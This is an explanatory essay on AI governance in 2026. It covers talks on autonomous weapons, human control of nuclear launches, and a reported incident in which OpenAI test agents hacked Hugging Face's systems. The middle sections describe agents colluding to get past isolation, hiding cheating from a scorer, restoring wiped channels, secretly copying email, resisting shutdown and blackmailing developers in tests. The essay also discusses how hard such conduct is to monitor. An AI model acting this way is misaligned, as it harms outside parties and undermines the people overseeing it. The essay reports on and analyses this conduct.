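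On land, defence is harder to separate from attack. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack by itself is much more useful to an army trying to stop an invasion. A country that gave up such drones while its enemy kept them could lose territory and lives. The ICRC's proposal would limit Ukraine's use of them, since a drone that hunts soldiers without a pilot targets people directly. Supporters reply that a treaty would bind both sides, but this only helps if Russia joins and complies.

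Verification is perhaps the most difficult problem. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may look identical and differ by a few lines of software, and an army could change the code after inspectors had read it. Supporters of a treaty can answer that armies have largely observed the Convention's ban on blinding lasers without inspectors, but commanders never needed those lasers very much and have strong reasons to want autonomous drones. Requiring armies to record who approved each attack might help investigators after an unlawful strike, though it would not reveal a secret programme.

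Some roboticists also argue that machines could kill fewer civilians, because they don't panic, take revenge or shoot early to save themselves. They may be right, but a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths if attacks become more frequent. In an invented example, soldiers who carry out 100 attacks and hit the wrong target in 10 per cent of them make 10 mistakes. Machines that are wrong only 4 per cent of the time, but make attacks cheap enough to carry out 1,000, make 40. An army might choose to attack less often, but cheap and fast weapons do not encourage that.

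Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups object to a machine deciding that a person should die, even if it picks the right person by military standards. Pope Francis likewise did not think accuracy was enough in the case of the judge and the prisoner.

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. In a sense it does, as the parties agreed in 2019. But the law requires judgements, such as whether an attack would harm too many civilians for its military benefit, and doesn't specify how much of that judgement a person must make, which new rules could do.

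### How far armies have already gone

In 2021, UN experts on Libya reported that forces there had used drones, including a Turkish model capable of autonomous attack, to hunt retreating fighters. They did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed a person without an operator's approval. Such a death is hard to confirm because a drone's wreckage does not show who or what chose the target. Investigators would need its software, its communication records or an honest account from the army that launched it.

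Accounts from 2026 are firmer in tone. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* cites activists who say that forces in a few conflict zones have used armed drones that can strike independently, although not widely. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that operators in Ukraine increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one. Manufacturers there expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but they expect people to keep deciding on strikes. An army short of operators may not stick to that intention.

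Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that it was only a matter of time before drones attacked people with no human involved, and that rules on AI in weapons were as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Ukraine has been developing more autonomous drones while he asks for these rules. The two positions are reasonably consistent, since Ukraine is at war and would like its enemy to face the same limits.

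Weapons that leave the final decision to a person can also weaken human control. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, reports that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, and that the United States and Israel have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Iran and Gaza. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers share that work, so each may have had much longer to consider a target, but the pace gives them a reason to trust whatever the software suggests. A treaty that covered only weapons without a human operator would not restrict this kind of warfare.

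### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September 2026, nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons as a basis for negotiation, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft, according to RBC-Ukraine, and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, which is the check that saves the driver in the lorry example.

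The Convention's parties then met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference. The conference could have ordered treaty negotiations, as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed. In October, with the support of 163 states, a General Assembly committee had approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. In Geneva, about 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

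Russia held up the agenda on the first day, demanding limits on participation by the EU and non-governmental organisations and accusing the EU of politicising the talks. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal then shrank. A clear majority had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

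On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. Under this mandate, government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

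Løvold's account is detailed but partisan, since he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. He blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, but the objections he reports from the last hours are Russian. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates had looked for a compromise while Russia had not acted in good faith. The Americans were still reluctant to accept binding rules, and according to RBC-Ukraine they had suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can agree on a whole treaty in 15 months.

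Opposition to a binding treaty was also wider than headlines suggest. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet it also describes European and NATO countries in general, along with China and Iran, as supporting or open to a new protocol. Some governments may have preferred a voluntary text but been unwilling to block a treaty.

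Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC said countries had missed an opportunity, which seems closer to the truth, because after more than a decade of preparation the parties did not even commit to negotiating, and any of them can still block the result in 2028.

Supporters could now leave the Convention and write a treaty among themselves, as a group of countries did with cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would probably be stronger but cover fewer of the armies that matter. It might still make autonomous weapons disreputable and discourage companies from selling them. But treaties of this kind are fragile in wartime. Several countries have moved to leave the similar ban on landmines, which many governments had considered one of the great successes of disarmament.

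### People should decide on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently.

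China had never made this statement before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). In The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. He called the principle "a good place to start". Neither president gave up anything he wanted, which helps explain why they could agree while their governments were quarrelling over computer chips.

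The statement is not a formal agreement, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out. It requires no inspections, and either country could abandon it without breaking a treaty. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still describes it as useful, because it reduced fears that major powers might automate a launch and showed that they could agree on the subject.

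The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, which a president bases on what other people and machines tell him. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If AI analysed the satellite data, estimated the chance of an attack and listed the possible responses, a president might have ten minutes to question any of it before making the final decision. He would have control in the statement's sense, but he would be very vulnerable to automation bias.

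In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the wider system of nuclear command, control and communications, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It called for human control and oversight of that whole system until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. China must therefore have abstained.

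These votes suggest that the nuclear powers prefer promises they word themselves, not that they want machines to launch missiles. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions about nuclear use. They may have disliked the wider scope, or the opening lines, which call the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where countries might have agreed on something broader, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

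### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing over the word "negotiate". The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He said they had also agreed that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

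Bessent's version goes beyond nuclear weapons, and a nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action. In that sense Trump has accepted the substance of what Biden agreed to. But Bessent did not repeat the sentence from Lima in his reported remarks, and his own wording is looser. Biden and Xi spoke of human control over a decision, while Bessent spoke of a person being "involved" in it, which does not require control. Bessent also moved between "any" military decision and "major" ones, and the second term would hardly cover a small attack, such as one on a single lorry.

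*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. American delegates in Geneva mentioned that the two presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but would not commit to a binding treaty. Under Bessent's wording, the lieutenant with six drones and 15 seconds to stop each attack would presumably count as involved.

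## The warnings of July to September 2026

On 1 July 2026 the UN Scientific Panel published a preliminary report. Most of its evidence about losing control of AI came from laboratories, where AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, according to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reported that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as it became more capable. Twelve weeks later, the heads of two leading AI companies told the Security Council that AI could endanger all of humanity.

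The main reason for the change was that AI agents under test had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Timing also helped, because world leaders were due in New York in late September, the UN had a new expert panel that could write about the incidents, and France, which held the Security Council presidency, wanted a meeting on AI. If the incidents had happened in January, they would probably have taken longer to reach the Council.

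### What the companies disclosed

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its advanced models had compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company through which developers share AI models and data. The models did this during an internal test of their cybersecurity skills, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026). The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Common Dreams credits Hugging Face with raising the alarm.

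METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) revealed the scale of the case on 26 August. METR is a non-profit that evaluates whether AI systems could become dangerous, and two of its staff investigated the case with a contractor from Redwood Research. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* gives their main figures. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

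OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time and called the episode the first known case of a group of agents "acting offensively without authorization". The agents had also gained access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers and exposed some of its internal data to the public internet, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

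Other disclosures followed. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced in late July that its Claude models had gained access to the production systems of three organisations during tests. Meta reported a smaller case, and Google disclosed at least one. In September OpenAI added six instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Some cases did no damage. In one that OpenAI disclosed in November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

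In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the July incident had a victim outside the company that built the agents, and that victim could complain in public.

### What the agents were trying to do

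In August it emerged that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored and to hide how they had got their answers. The first reports had suggested that they wanted to steal the answers. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* explains that 30 to 40 per cent of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found another way to produce the right answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read their working and mark them down for cheating.

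They feared a scorer that did not exist, and they would have received full marks anyway. They behaved like a pupil who copies his homework, then breaks into the school to find out whether the teacher checks for copying.

Social Europe's article describes the agents' behaviour as obedience rather than rebellion, because they broke out of their test environment to serve an assigned goal more perfectly. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN Scientific Panel as writing that they pursued "a goal that developers had not assigned". Both descriptions fit the facts, because OpenAI had assigned the tasks, but training had reinforced the habit of getting a good result by forbidden means.

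The first description assumes that agency is the capacity to set one's own goals. The article's test for this is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values. A minority of the agents refused to join the attack and called it "unethical", which seems to count against the argument. However, they also gave the reason that the attack was outside the scope of their task, which suggests some obedience.

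Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for the others. If agents make such sacrifices for each other, a company should be careful about using one to supervise another. The investigators themselves relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, because they could not read all the material in the time available. They did not notice it lying, but were "not confident we would have detected it", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous", because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

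OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, limiting the investigators to the week of the attack and allowing them only a few days in its offices. The agents had been misbehaving for about two months. The investigators' account of the agents' motives is the best available, but it may need correcting, especially for the weeks they could not examine.

### What the incidents prove

The incidents show that AI agents can work against their developers' intentions for weeks, in large numbers and in other people's systems, and that a leading AI company may not notice. OpenAI had wiped the agents' communication channels between a training phase and the later test, but the agents set them up again because training had reinforced the behaviour. To regain control, engineers may therefore have to change the model as well as clean the computers.

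Bengio said that all three conditions for loss of control (the ability, the tendency and the setting) had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The computers the agents entered were real, but OpenAI had given the agents an artificial task that tested their hacking skills, which presumably made them more likely to hack than an everyday task would have.

OpenAI stopped the agents once it found them, so the incidents do not prove that people would be unable to regain control. Hiding some cheating from an imaginary examiner is also much easier than permanently preventing a company's engineers and everyone else from shutting a system down.

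They should still change people's estimates, though not everyone's by the same amount. In the earlier invented example, a pessimist put the probabilities of the ability, the tendency and the setting at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and a sceptic put them at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose that after the summer both raise only the tendency, to 0.7 and 0.4:

$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \approx 32\%, \qquad 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \approx 4\%.$$

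The pessimist's upper limit rises from 23 to 32 per cent, and the sceptic's roughly quadruples. They still disagree by a factor of about nine, down from 25.

Part of the change was in how "loss of control" was defined. In February, Bengio and his colleagues on the International AI Safety Report had used the term only for AI outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In September, the UN Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, defined it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The July incident does not meet the February definition but arguably meets the September one, at least while it lasted, because OpenAI had failed to constrain its agents.

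This helps explain why the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, while others still described loss of control as a future danger. The panel's members used "severe loss of control" only for the worst cases and did not predict that such a case would occur. A minister who hears that loss of control has begun should therefore ask which kind the speaker means.

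Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was not sure that there would be another warning before it was too late. Her judgement deserves attention because she had studied the case closely, but nobody can verify the 50% figure, because nobody knows how far away a takeover is.

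### Türk at the Human Rights Council

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened the Human Rights Council's session in Geneva on 7 September. He said he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*, UN recording and transcript). He called for "cast iron guarantees" that AI is safe and secure, and for countries involved in making AI to agree on red lines with independent verification. He also promised to write to the companies.

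Türk said that AI was too powerful if it escaped its testing environment or blackmailed developers to prevent them from turning it off. An AI had just escaped its testing environment. The reports of blackmail came from staged tests, which show what a model may do in a contrived situation but not how often it would do so in an office. He relied on the insiders for the larger claim about humanity.

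He was also attacking some of the same people. He said "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI, and that the freedom they talked about was little more than freedom to exploit other people's data. We can reasonably distrust a company's praise for its product and still listen when it says the product is dangerous, unless the warning is also a kind of praise.

Türk wanted people to control AI systems, and he also announced that the effect of digital tools on "our human agency" would be a priority for the years ahead. He began the speech by criticising technology moguls, populists and others who tell people that current trends are inevitable. His criticism implies that people lose some of their independence as soon as they believe they have no choice.

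Türk used "existential" broadly. His office said the risks included disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems, according to Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). A country can recover from most such disruptions. In a later statement that month, he warned of existential risks to "every aspect of our lives" and of irreversible change. The reference to "every aspect of our lives" is closer to how Kamala Harris used the word in 2023, while the warning of irreversible change is closer to how it is used by researchers who fear a permanent loss of control.

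### Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned the same week. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. His post had 153 million views within 36 hours. It was useful as an insider's account of what his colleagues believed, but it did not show that they were right.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had wanted to build AI carefully while competing to build the best. He now argued that this was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

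One warning was that since roughly that summer AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, threatens human control even if no model misbehaves. If a team needs three months to test a model properly and the company releases a new one every two months, the team falls further behind each time.

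His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei accepted that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he thought a more capable group of agents with similarly bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a remotely controlled network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

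This would count as a catastrophe under the Delphi study's financial threshold of $100 billion. It would still not be a permanent loss of control, because people could presumably rebuild the internet, though at great expense. Amodei presented the 6 to 12 months as a worry and did not calculate them. Critics should be able to tell by September 2027 whether he was roughly right about agents' abilities, even if no such attack takes place.

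He also explained that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so he compared studying their alignment to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in interesting ways, which makes them worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, companies would spend the time on improving their operations, on alignment and testing, and on interpretability, the work of finding out what happens inside a model.

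This is a good explanation of why he changed his mind, but it is less reassuring about the years in between, because companies kept making models more capable until they were dangerous enough to study.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, examine how it trains models and report incidents.
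- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He did not mean by "pacing" that companies should stop training models. He was mainly concerned with human control of AI systems, though he also wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology. He discussed national independence only for the United States, arguing that pacing need not sacrifice its lead. If his plan worked, people in a country such as Brazil would be safer from runaway AI but would still depend on a few American companies.

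Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed to the right path. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from a dangerous product, but it would not have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributed mainly to a research model used only internally.

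### The UN panel's first thematic brief

On 21 September, the day Finland and other countries called for control of frontier AI, the UN Scientific Panel published a thematic brief on the incident. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that OpenAI's staff had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The graver concern, it said, was that the way companies now train agents can give them goals nobody intended, and that agents may then break safety rules they know about and hide what they have done.

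The panel's members distinguished incompetence from misalignment. If a courier company's software sends parcels to the wrong streets because its maps are poor, better maps will fix the problem. But if the software has learned to mark undelivered parcels as delivered because its developers rewarded it for fast deliveries, making it cleverer may only help it avoid being caught. The panel's members classed the July incident as misalignment. This is probably the panel's most important point for governments, because it means they cannot simply wait for better AI to solve the problem.

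The members also said the problem concerns the UN because AI failures can cross company and national borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A small country whose only hospital system behaves oddly might not know that the same thing has happened in four other places. The members suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's responsibility.

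In its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It made no recommendations, as its mandate requires, but reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and several layers of safeguards. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, warned that these may not be enough once agents are harder to monitor. The panel used stronger language in its press release, published on the eve of the leaders' speeches: "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling."

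Of that month's warnings, this one used "human control" in the narrowest and clearest sense, to mean people's ability to direct, constrain and stop a system. Its evidence was also the most careful, but much of it was second-hand, drawn from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and earlier research. The panel's agreement with METR therefore does not independently confirm what the agents did.

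### Guterres and other leaders in New York

The next day António Guterres gave his farewell address to world leaders as UN Secretary-General. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI and warned against killer robots. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute and wants much stricter limits. Guterres was using the vocabulary of Amodei, an AI company's chief executive, whose essay had appeared ten days earlier.

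When the panel published its preliminary report in July, Guterres had said that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand". Pacing AI development follows fairly naturally from that remark, since slower progress would give people more time to understand AI. He was concerned with humanity's collective influence and, on weapons, with human decisions about killing. The panel's brief, published a day earlier, was the obvious evidence for the first concern.

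Emmanuel Macron and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also pressed for stronger controls. Stubb's government had led the previous day's call for human direction and oversight of AI. In June Macron had worried mainly about powerful models reaching authoritarian regimes, a danger of the wrong people controlling AI rather than of people losing control of it. Donald Trump, who had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, rejected any international scheme.

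Some of the week's concern was about other subjects, such as the use of force. The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, feared that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, argued for acting early, warning that "the cost of today's hesitation" must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Rishi Sunak had made the same argument in a 2023 speech, but he could cite only what experts expected, while speakers in September 2026 could cite an incident.

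### The Security Council on 23 September

Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke at the Security Council meeting that France convened. "We could lose control of the future to AI", Altman said, as quoted in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly.

Altman's sentence is about humanity's collective influence rather than control of a particular system. It could describe a sudden takeover or a slow loss in which ministers and companies hand over one decision after another. A government would need different policies for the two cases. Altman also spoke of "giving people more power over their own lives", which is personal autonomy. He and Amodei both warned against concentrating AI's power in one company or country.

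Amodei was more specific. He asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, work out how to verify what models can do, and set common standards for testing for loss of control and misuse. These requests concern human control of systems, and engineers could start on them without agreeing on what humanity's future should look like.

Delangue, who spoke remotely, could explain the danger from experience rather than forecasts because his company, Hugging Face, had suffered the attack. According to Aguirre, all three speakers called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Disclosure matters particularly to a company like Hugging Face, which may have to defend itself against agents that somebody else is testing.

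The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI both to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the dawn of the atomic age. The dangers in these comparisons are, respectively, a machine that stops obeying people and a weapon that does what its users intend. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for the first danger but hardly any for the second.

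Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the company heads "are telling us in stark terms" that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right", he added. The argument had moved far since the Council's first debate in 2023, when Jack Clark of Anthropic asked governments not to rely on what companies told them. Miliband was now citing the companies' own warnings as a reason to act.

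### Whether the companies gain from the alarm

Company heads may have commercial reasons for such warnings. Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft registration to US regulators, a first step towards selling shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Investors may take a warning that a product might take over the internet as a sign that the product is very capable. Strict rules could favour companies that can afford to comply. Amodei mentioned in his essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage.

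In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins argues that alarmed commentators uncritically accepted a story that suited the industry. In his view, OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, which then followed a logical path to an outside server. He is partly right, and the UN panel also blamed poor security. But the worry remains, because companies will keep making mistakes in their restrictions, and what agents do when they find those mistakes matters.

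*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues more specifically that words like "rogue" hide the decisions of the people who designed the environment and managed the company, and that investigators who concentrate on the agents' behaviour may build OpenAI's defence for it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first saw the case mainly as a security issue and later attributed it to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The new account may well be more accurate, but it also makes the incident sound less like negligence.

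The company heads asked for limits on themselves, and this is the usual reply to their critics. Amodei's first step is a real concession, since it would let outsiders see how Anthropic trains its models and report incidents. Altman promised the same, and OpenAI said that it had slowed some research while it strengthened its security. But the outside evaluators would have no power to stop what they report, and the steps that would slow the whole industry depend on other companies and on governments. Slowing every company together would also keep the leading ones ahead, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would come "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

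The disclosures have also exposed the company to investigation. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident. This makes it unlikely that the alarm was only a marketing exercise, although a company under investigation has good reason to care whether people blame its agents or its managers.

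Governments can accept the warning without trusting what the companies say about their motives, because Hugging Face discovered the attack and METR examined it. But METR worked with records that OpenAI supplied, on OpenAI's terms, and the UN panel's members relied partly on METR. US Representative Suhas Subramanyam said he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies still report such incidents voluntarily.

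## Who should keep AI under control, September to December 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. Few governments would openly dispute its main claim, that AI must remain under human control, but governments disagree about which humans should have that control. By early December they had produced several declarations and very little law.

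The President of the Republic of Finland published a list of 22 first signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries besides the Commission, possibly because President Stubb and his prime minister both signed. About half of the countries are European, and the others include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Australia and Canada. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

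Other leaders can still join. France was not on the 21 September list, and later reports differ on whether it has signed. President Emmanuel Macron has also gathered signatures for his own text, the Paris Call for AI Security, which may have added to the confusion.

### What the signatories want

They made three demands, each addressed to a different group:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
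- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries everywhere have access to expertise.
- UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" for frontier AI.

"Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, because a company can always drop its own rule. Making a rule mandatory takes a law, and most of the signatories could start on one in their own countries without waiting for the UN.

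Testing before release would not have prevented the summer's incidents either. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that they all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. Companies would also need rules on how to run a test safely, such as limits on which networks an agent can reach during the test.

The heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown earlier that month. But the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down, The Straits Times noted.

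### How the proposed institution might work

The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. The signatories left the details to later negotiations. In an invented case, it might work like this:

1. Member states agree that a model crosses a threshold if it can copy itself to an outside computer in at least 5 of 100 attempts.
2. A company tests its new model and reports that it succeeded twice. Inspectors visit, make sure that they have the same model, repeat the test with better instructions and count seven successes.
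3. The institution calls the member states to a meeting. They ask the company's government to keep the model off the internet until the company has fixed the problem.

The meeting is the weakest part of the plan. The institution could bring governments together, but the call's signatories did not propose giving it the power to order companies to act. The company might keep running the model while diplomats discuss the agenda.

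People often compare a proposed AI institution with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors count fuel rods, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with a country's records. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can report that country to the UN Security Council. The IAEA doesn't punish anyone itself, so an AI institution without the power to punish would not be unusual.

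Plutonium is easier to inspect than an AI model because it is a physical substance, and its weight doesn't depend on who measures it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. An AI model is a file that people can copy onto a drive, and its abilities depend partly on the tools and instructions they give it after the test. It may also behave better than usual when it detects a test.

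Rare behaviour is particularly hard to rule out. If a model tries to escape once in every 1,000 runs on average, the chance that inspectors see nothing in 500 runs is

$$0.999^{500} \approx 61\%.$$

Inspectors would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one attempt. If a company ran a million agents, it could expect about 1,000 attempts. The calculation optimistically assumes that the model behaves the same way when inspectors are present.

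Computing power is easier to check. The largest training runs need a great deal of electricity and huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count the chips and read the electricity meter to learn how much computing a company does, but not what it is computing. A finished model can also run on far less equipment than it took to train.

The political problem may be harder than the technical one. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspection. The AI institution would mainly have to inspect companies in the United States and China, but neither country was among the first signatories, and inspecting other countries would not reassure many people.

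### Washington, Beijing and London

Donald Trump accepts some control of AI but opposes "any form of globalist regulation". "We have to watch it", he said of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the Security Council in September, the American delegate objected to handing responsibility to international organisations.

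The best case for the American position is that control works only if somebody can enforce it. Most of the leading companies are American, so an American law could bind them, whereas a UN body would depend on governments to enforce its decisions. Voters can also remove a government that regulates badly. Regulators who already supervise aircraft or medicines know what a dangerous failure looks like in their field. If a new regulator delays a useful drug by a year, some patients will die waiting.

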